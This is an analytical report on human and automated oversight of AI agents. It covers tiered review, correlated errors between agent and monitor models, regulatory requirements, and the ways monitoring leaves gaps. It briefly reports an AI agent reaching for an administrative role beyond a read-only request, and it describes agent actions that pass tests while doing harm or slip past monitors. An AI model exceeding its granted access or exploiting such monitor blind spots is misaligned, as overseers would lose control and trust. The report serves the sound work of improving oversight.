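The override rate is the share of the monitor's flags that reviewers reverse. It does not measure whether they reverse the right ones. In the running example, perfect reviewers would stop the 17 dangerous actions among the 417 flagged and release the other 400, an override rate of 96%. Reviewers who approved everything without reading it would have a similar rate, 100%, but would stop no dangerous actions. A team that refused 17 harmless actions and released all the dangerous ones would have the same rate as the perfect reviewers.

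Average review time per case can hide cursory reviews. If reviewers spend ten minutes on each of a few interesting cases and three seconds on each of the others, the average may still look reasonable. Comparing review times for each kind of case is more useful.

To compare review under normal load with review given unlimited time, Reid and colleagues recommend taking past cases and first establishing the right answers with enough time and resources. The organisation then measures how many of the errors its reviewers catch under their usual load. Suppose a group working without a deadline finds 54 dangerous actions in a set of old cases, and reviewers at normal load stop 30 of them. More time, fewer cases or better tools might have prevented the other 24 mistakes. If the group missed another six dangerous actions, the test won't count them, because it measures reviewers only against known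 failures. The group should also agree beforehand on what counts as an acceptable risk, since some apparent mistakes will otherwise be differences of opinion.

A reviewer can make the correct decision without understanding the case, so Reid and colleagues also suggest giving reviewers a sample of finished work and asking them to reconstruct what happened, why it happened, what evidence the agents used, and where a person could have stepped in. The organisation would record the account's accuracy, how long it took, which handoffs between agents the reviewer missed, and how confident the reviewer felt. High confidence in a wrong account is a bad sign because that reviewer won't ask for help.

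These measures matter only if the organisation acts on them. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer, by risk level and time period. If the caseload exceeds that maximum, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. They leave the organisation to choose the maximum. They also advise reserving some decisions for people, so that reviewers keep the skills the job requires.

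Whether a reviewer's decision controls what the agent does needs a separate test. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action still runs, from an effective gate, in which the rejection prevents the action. An organisation can check this by having a reviewer reject a harmless test action and then confirming that it never ran. It should repeat the test with the notification service switched off and with nobody answering, to check whether the system's default when no one responds matches the design.

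Even good human review may add little if it seldom changes what happens. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues that banks need evidence of where intervention catches serious problems, where it changes what the agent does, and where it only adds delay. He accepts that a checkpoint may be necessary for audit or accountability even if people rarely intervene, but says the bank should be able to explain which risk the checkpoint controls. MongoDB sells to banks that are building such systems, but the advice is sensible regardless.

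### A large trial of tiered review

No one has published a randomised trial of tiered oversight for AI agents, but medicine has a large trial of tiered review. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, in Sweden's national breast-screening programme, randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to have their breast X-rays read in one of two ways. In the standard group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the other group, an AI program scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the program also gave the radiologists decision support.

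The researchers first checked that the new arrangement was safe. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the interim analysis covered the first 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 with standard reading. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, so the researchers treated it only as evidence that detection had not fallen. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

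The difference was clearer in the whole trial population. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, reports that 6.4 cancers were found per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without, a 29% increase, while the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. That is around 75 more cancers in a group of about 53,000 women. A single reader for everyone would have halved the reading, so most of the saving came from examinations that no longer had a second reader.

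Finding more cancers doesn't by itself show that the new arrangement missed fewer important ones, because some of the additional cancers might have grown too slowly to ever cause harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which women discover through symptoms after a clear screening result and before the next planned screening.

There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading. That is 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers had set out to show that AI support would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and the result met that test. So radiologists did much less reading without a large increase in missed cancers, and perhaps with a decrease.

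Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant increase. The increase depends partly on the additional cancers found at screening, so it would overstate the benefit if many of them were harmless. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

The trial is good evidence that a fast automated score can help an organisation decide where to spend human attention. It is weaker evidence for letting actions through without human review, as happens with 99.6% of actions in the running example, because every examination in MASAI had at least one human reader. In the comparison of versions, the older program, which MASAI used, gave scores below 10 to about 13% of the cancers that screening had found. If nobody had read the examinations with lower scores, screening would have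 missed cancers like these.

A missed cancer also tends to be discovered later. Researchers can wait and count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. These make up around 30% of the cancers in screened women, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. With AI agents, someone may notice a deleted database within minutes, but the organisation may never trace a leaked token or a quietly corrupted table back to the agent's action.

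Even when harm appears, a reader may not have made a mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier images of 119 interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in 37 and none in the other 82. An organisation that traces harm to an unflagged action should likewise check whether the record available at the time contained any sign of danger. If it didn't, a more attentive monitor would not have helped, and the organisation needs better information or a safer default.

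The examinations in MASAI could wait a few days for a radiologist with little harm, so the trial provides no evidence about veto windows that last only minutes. Cancer was also over 30 times as common among the women screened as dangerous actions are in the running example.

It is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from assigning readers by score and how much from the support they received while reading. Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, separated the two. Two radiologists read each image without seeing the AI's result, and any image above a set risk score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This also did better than ordinary double reading. A similar design for agents would bring in a second reviewer whenever the first reviewer's provisional decision differed from the monitor's.

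An organisation could borrow MASAI's method by randomly assigning sessions to two arrangements. Suppose it wants to know whether a new monitor halves the 3.4 dangerous actions a day that get past the old one. With the traffic split evenly, it would need about 49 such actions under the old monitor and 25 under the new one to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. That would take about a month if all of them were discovered, and longer if many were missed.

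### What regulators ask of reviewers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Many systems that assess job applicants or people's creditworthiness are high-risk. Most coding agents are not, but an agent that rejected loan applications could be.

The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Safely stopping an agent halfway through a database migration could take considerable design work.

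The Act also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The survey of developers' approval habits suggests that awareness alone may not achieve much. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate for reviewers, but seeded tests could give a company some evidence that its reviewers can do what the article describes.

The Act sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

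These duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Singapore has addressed agents more directly, though the detailed material is not binding. In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published the Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) framework with a group of banks and technology companies. Fintech News Singapore reports that SAFR covers agents that can start payments, submit trading orders or approve credit applications. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper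 on safeguards for AI agents in finance*, it sets out how an institution authorises an agent's actions, what triggers human oversight, and what the system records at each decision.

SAFR assumes that agents act at a speed "beyond practical human intervention", as Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI* puts it. But it also provides for human review before an action takes effect, which is possible if the action is held until a reviewer responds. A bank that follows the framework will therefore need to hold the actions it escalates and have enough reviewers to handle them. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

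MAS stated its expectations separately on 7 October 2026, in guidelines for all financial institutions and all kinds of AI. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* lists human oversight, testing and monitoring among the controls that institutions should apply in proportion to the risk. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that institutions should consider how much autonomy they give the AI when they assess that risk.

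The requirements for governance and risk assessment take effect on 7 October 2027, and those for controls over the life of a system follow a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance it needs for agents.

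## Whether the fast monitor closes the comprehension gap or moves it

An organisation can measure the errors of both tiers and still not know whether its reviewers understand what they approve. A fast monitor reduces the number of cases they see, but doesn't necessarily make any of those cases easier to judge.

The argument that the monitor closes the comprehension gap has three premises:

1. Most actions need no human understanding.
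2. The monitor can tell which actions do.
3. A person can understand the few that remain in the time available.

If all three are true, people understand everything they need to. The argument is a reconstruction, and the companies that sell coding agents come closest to holding it. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a separate agent that replaces the user's approval in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They say this agent has made OpenAI more confident about running long tasks without a person approving steps as they happen. Anthropic reports that its auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. But it doesn't claim this for the hardest cases, and it calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement" for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

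### Most actions need no human understanding

Codex works inside a sandbox and needs approval only to go beyond it. OpenAI reports that sessions with Auto-review stop for a person about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval, and that the reviewing agent approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

The 99% figure comes from the monitor's own verdicts, so it is weak evidence that a person would have had nothing to add. The sandbox supports the premise better. If an agent can change only the files in a scratch folder, nobody has to understand its edits to know that they can't damage the customer database. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation advises organisations with too many routine requests to fix the sandbox's boundary first, instead of teaching the reviewing agent to approve them.

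The premise is less secure when a system exempts a whole type of action from checking. *Measuring the Permission Gate* attributes auto mode's high miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks particularly to file edits, which the classifier never checks. Most edits to a project are harmless and easy to reverse, but an edited file may control what the company releases to customers.

Actions that need no attention individually can also add up to something that does. After 400 small edits to a billing program, somebody should understand the resulting program, even though nobody has to understand each edit. Trębacz (2025) warns in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that people enter an "oh no zone" of unreliable control if their ability to verify code doesn't keep up with the amount that AI systems write.

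### The fifty actions that take an hour

The third premise can fail even if the monitor is perfect. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions. A person could understand 950 of them in a minute each and the other 50 in an hour each, so understanding them all would take 3,950 minutes. A perfect monitor lets the 950 easy actions through and escalates only the 50 hard ones. This cuts the number of actions to review by 95%, but it cuts the time needed to understand them by only 24%, from 3,950 minutes to 3,000. The average time per reviewed action rises from about four minutes to sixty.

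These times are invented, and the result depends heavily on how hard the hard cases are.

| Minutes to understand each hard action | Total minutes for all 1,000 actions | Share of the work that perfect filtering removes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,450 | 66% |
| 19 | 1,900 | 50% |
| 60 | 3,950 | 24% |
| 240 | 12,950 | 7% |

Filtering still helps a great deal, because it lets a reviewer with eight hours spend almost ten minutes on each of the 50 hard actions instead of 29 seconds on each of the 1,000. But each hard case needs an hour. The reviewer could instead understand eight cases properly and refuse or postpone the other 42.

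Hiring seven reviewers would provide enough hours for all 50 cases. But if each action runs after ten minutes unless someone vetoes it, hiring them would not help, because each review takes an hour. The number of actions that nobody could understand before they ran would still be 50, the same as without the monitor.

The third premise is therefore true only if the hard cases are fairly quick to understand, if someone has studied them beforehand, or if the action can wait. Holding every escalated action until reviewers finish would give them enough time, but the agents would lose some of the speed that made the monitor necessary.

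### What the monitor has to know

The second premise has a different weakness. Suppose a user asks an agent to simplify a payroll program, and the agent changes one line so that the program rounds overtime to the nearest quarter hour. The edit is small and reversible, and it passes the tests. But the company has agreed with a union to pay overtime by the minute, and that agreement appears in neither the code nor the request.

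The monitor would have no particular reason to escalate the edit unless it had information about the agreement, which is the fact the human reviewer was supposed to contribute. With that information, it could block the edit itself or alert the reviewer to the problem.

Many cases are easier to recognise. When a user at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing records, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. Anthropic says auto mode caught the mismatch. The monitor only had to compare the request with the role, and didn't need to know why the user wanted the records.

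A monitor can also escalate when it is unsure. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied people and an AI system checking facts in AI-written text. Combining their ratings according to the AI's confidence gave better results than relying on either alone. This is good evidence that a monitor's confidence can sometimes reflect the limits of its knowledge. But escalating when unsure would help with the payroll edit only if the monitor had some doubt about it, and nothing the monitor can see gives a reason for doubt.

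A monitor can fail almost completely at sorting hard cases. In Turan's set of 125 mostly difficult actions, the monitor could catch every dangerous action only by escalating nearly all the safe ones too. A monitor would do better on ordinary work, which contains far more easy actions, but the second premise matters most for the difficult ones.

### Four places where the gap can reappear

If the monitor doesn't supply the missing understanding, people need it somewhere else. The four places listed below come from analysis, not a published finding, though each has some evidence behind it.

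The first is trust in the monitor. OpenAI calls Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The agent has no more permissions than before, but a model now gives approvals that a person used to give. Instead of having to understand each command, users have to know whether to believe the monitor's verdicts.

Foster argues that engineers should enforce the most important limits in a separate mechanism that is small enough to verify, because nobody can verify every plan an agent might generate. This works well for a short rule that blocks deletions without a recent backup, since an engineer can read the whole rule. It works much less well when the monitor is a large AI model, because its users have to rely on test results.

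The comprehension gap can also move to the choice of threshold. Turan's scheme assigns a loss of 50 to letting the most dangerous kind of action through, and a loss of 1 to escalating either that kind of action or a harmless one. Escalation therefore has the lower expected loss whenever the chance that an action is of the most dangerous kind is above 2%. If the loss for a miss were 20, the threshold would be 5%. An action with a 4% chance of being that dangerous would go to a reviewer under the first figure but run without review under the second, although the monitor's estimate is the same.

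Turan chose the ratio of 50 and acknowledges that a less extreme one would change the best threshold. Whoever chooses such a number is deciding about thousands of actions they will never see, and may be thinking mainly about complaints. OpenAI accepted that its automatic code reviewer would find somewhat fewer faults in return for fewer false alarms, because people bypass tools that are slow or noisy. That reason is sensible, but it considers how people react to false alarms, not how much harm the missed faults would do.

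The gap can also move into the summary that the reviewer reads. If a monitor turns an hour-long case into a five-minute summary, the reviewer may understand the summary perfectly but still depend on the monitor for the other 55 minutes of investigation. If the monitor missed the invoicing program that still needs the old address column, the reviewer won't learn about it from the summary.

The content of the summary matters. Jain and colleagues found that people relied too much on an AI assistant when it showed them its explanation, confidence and verdict, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. A monitor that takes the reviewer straight to the relevant database log can help them understand the case faster, but if it reports only "no remaining uses found", the reviewer has to take that conclusion on trust.

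Sometimes the monitor has no evidence to pass on. Jarmak points out that neither the agent nor the reviewer can examine a very large codebase in full, so reviewers lack the facts they need unless another part of the system has recorded them.

The last place the gap appears is in the cases the monitor never flags. In the running example, about 3.4 dangerous actions a day go ahead without anyone seeing them. The monitor didn't create all of this gap, since people who approve everything by reflex don't understand those actions either. But someone who approved a command may remember it when something breaks, which is impossible if nobody saw it.

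### When the agent and the monitor make the same mistakes

Unflagged cases are a bigger problem if the monitor resembles the agent, because the monitor may lack the same knowledge or misread the same instruction. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the wrong answers, they would have matched 33% of the time. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

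Models made more similar errors when they came from the same company, and also when they were more accurate. Kim and colleagues then used some models to grade the answers of others. The graders tended to overrate weaker models because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with written answers in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. A large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of those from a Llama model that did better on the multiple-choice versions of the questions. All nine judge models favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. Goel and colleagues warn that AI oversight may develop shared blind spots as models improve.

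More recent evidence suggests that variety among models helps but doesn't make their errors independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models. It rated two models as more different when a compression program was less able to exploit patterns shared by their answers to open-ended questions, after allowing for how often each character appeared. It then measured shared errors on ten separate sets of test questions, using a scale where 0 is the amount expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. The average was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Choosing dissimilar models might therefore roughly halve the excess of shared errors, though the study found an association and didn't test this experimentally.

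Whether two models come from different families is a poor guide to how much their errors differ. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. A second stage helped most, adding 10 percentage points, when its errors differed most from the first judge's. It added 3 points when the errors were most similar. This pattern is tentative because the paper compared only six arrangements.

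A second model can still find errors that the first one misses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a Claude model. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. A cheaper model from another company did no better than Claude reviewing in a new session.

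Asking many models to vote has a similar limit. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But for 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. This suggests that a tiered design could escalate disagreements to a person instead of letting the majority settle them, although reviewers might then receive more cases than they can handle.

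Voting reduces errors in some settings. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a vote among three versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites one in which combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

Adding monitors may help only up to a point if they share a blind spot. Suppose a monitor misses the 10% of dangerous actions where it shares the agent's misunderstanding and 17% of the rest, for an overall miss rate of about 25%. A second monitor with the same blind spot but otherwise independent errors lowers the rate to about 13%. A third lowers it to just above 10%, and no number of similar monitors can get it below 10%. These figures are invented, but *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses such a "blind-spot ceiling" in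 more detail.

A model can also be worse at judging its own work in the reply that produced it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate code they had just written. In a fresh conversation, the ratings separated working code from faulty code with a score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.89 when a model rated the code in the same reply in which it wrote it. More reasoning didn't reliably help.

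A separate monitor should avoid this bias even if it runs on the same model, because merely telling a model that it wrote the code had little effect. But the monitor may still share the agent's mistaken beliefs. Khullar and colleagues also warn that developers who test a monitor on fixed examples, instead of actions it has just generated, can overestimate how well it will check its own work.

Most of this evidence comes from exam questions and code review, so it doesn't establish how often an agent and its monitor will overlook the same dangerous deletion. It still makes independent errors a poor default assumption, especially when both models are capable.

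### Understanding worked out in advance

Even if the monitor only moves the gap, that can be worthwhile. A reviewer has minutes to judge an urgent case, while people testing a monitor can take weeks, ask colleagues and repeat an experiment. Suppose an organisation spends 200 hours testing a monitor that then screens 100,000 actions a day for 90 days. If reviewers spent those 200 hours checking the actions directly, they would have less than a tenth of a second for each, and few could learn much about an action in that time.

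This reply fails when the case depends on a fact that wasn't available during testing. If another team starts using the old address column a week after the tests end, the previous month's good results won't reveal the new risk. The monitor may have changed too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends remeasuring how independent the errors are whenever a model is updated, so the unhurried work has to be repeated.

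People can also decide in advance which kinds of action deserve caution. Foster recommends that services declare which actions are reversible. A monitor could then escalate the deletion of the address column without any information about invoices. For a single destructive command, this is a strong argument against the claim that a monitor must understand everything the reviewer understands.

Escalating every irreversible action works less well where such actions are routine. An agent might send customers 5,000 emails a day, and nobody can fully undo any of them. If the monitor escalates them all, reviewers can't keep up. To choose among them, the monitor has to identify the promises in each email and assess whether the company can keep them.

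Reversibility can depend on context, such as whether uploaded code goes to a private or a public repository. Anthropic's monitor now checks which kind of repository it is, but someone first had to realise that this mattered.

### When refusing is expensive and checking is hard

Stopping an action often takes less understanding than approving it. The reviewer of the address migration needed only seven minutes to learn that waiting would do little harm. If every refusal took so little time and did so little harm, reviewers could stop whatever they didn't understand, and the third premise would hardly matter.

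But the cost of refusals adds up. The reviewer in the earlier example can understand only eight of 50 hard cases in a day. If one hard case in 25 is dangerous, about 40 of the other 42 are harmless. Refusing all 42 costs about $2,000 if each mistaken refusal wastes $50 of work. If each mistaken refusal instead delays a product release at a cost of $5,000, the total is about $200,000, and refusing is worthwhile only if each dangerous action would do more than about $120,000 of harm.

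Somebody has to understand what an action would do to judge whether it would cause enough harm to justify stopping it. So when stopping the action would be very disruptive, the reviewer again needs an understanding that there was no time to gain. This is hardest when the action is a repair, because allowing it and stopping it may both do serious damage.

Another reply is that checking can be easier than doing. An agent may need an hour to find the change that makes a failing test pass, while a reviewer can run the test in a minute. If the test covers everything that matters, the reviewer can safely approve the change without retracing the agent's work.

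Often no such test exists. Even the mixed pair of reviewers in Song's experiment found little more than half the planted errors. Trębacz reports that OpenAI's code reviewer does much better with access to the whole repository than with only the changed lines, so a good check also requires broad context. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that even a large group of AI reviewers judges work against a specification it did not write and cannot question. The payroll edit could pass every test because nobody wrote one for the union agreement.

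### Harm from many harmless steps

All four replies can fail together when harm builds up gradually. Suppose an agent handles requests for access to files, and each day it lets a contractor's account read one more folder. Each grant matches a genuine request. An administrator could reverse it in seconds, refusing it would do almost no harm, and anyone could check it against the request. The monitor also handled such grants correctly in testing.

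After 300 days, the account can read most of the company's files, and so can anyone who steals its password. Reversing the last grant would remove almost none of this access, and a reviewer who saw only that grant would have good reason to approve it.

A limit on the total would help. The monitor could escalate the contractor's twenty-first folder without understanding anything about the folders or the contractor. But somebody must first realise that the folders are worth counting. A monitor that reviews the whole trajectory might notice a problem nobody anticipated, but it would have to understand where the sequence is leading. The 300 grants might also be spread across 300 separate tasks, in which case no single trajectory would show the build-up.

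### Telling closing from moving

Whether a monitor closes the gap or moves it will depend on the organisation and the kind of action. The observations below would help to tell which is happening, but they are proposals, and nobody has validated them as a set.

| What to observe | Suggests that the gap is closing | Suggests that the gap is moving |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' reasons for their decisions | They include facts the reviewers checked themselves | They mostly repeat the monitor's summary |
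| Test cases whose summary omits an important fact | Reviewers find the fact or say that they can't judge | Reviewers approve as readily as when the summary is complete |
| Hard cases reviewed again without a deadline | Reviewers usually reach the same correct decision | Reviewers often change a wrong decision |
| Unflagged actions on which a different kind of monitor disagrees | Investigators find that nearly all are harmless | Investigators find dangers that the agent and first monitor both missed |
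| The reason for the current threshold | Staff can say which dangers it lets through and why they accept them | Staff chose it to limit complaints or fit the number of reviewers |
| Running totals, such as access granted or money spent | Somebody reviews them and can explain them | Every step has an approval but nobody can explain the total |

An organisation should make the same observations before it introduces the monitor, or keep a comparison group without it. If reviewers already repeat the agent's explanation, repeating the monitor's summary instead is no worse, provided the summary is at least as accurate.

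Harm discovered later also helps show whether the monitor has closed the gap or moved it. Suppose an organisation traces 30 harmful actions in the three months before it introduces a monitor and finds that a person had approved 25 of them without understanding them. In the next three months it traces 12. A person had approved two of these without understanding them, and the monitor had never flagged the other ten. If the agents did similar work and investigators looked equally hard in both periods, the organisation has become much safer. But most of the remaining harm comes from actions that no reviewer saw, so giving reviewers more time would prevent very little of it.
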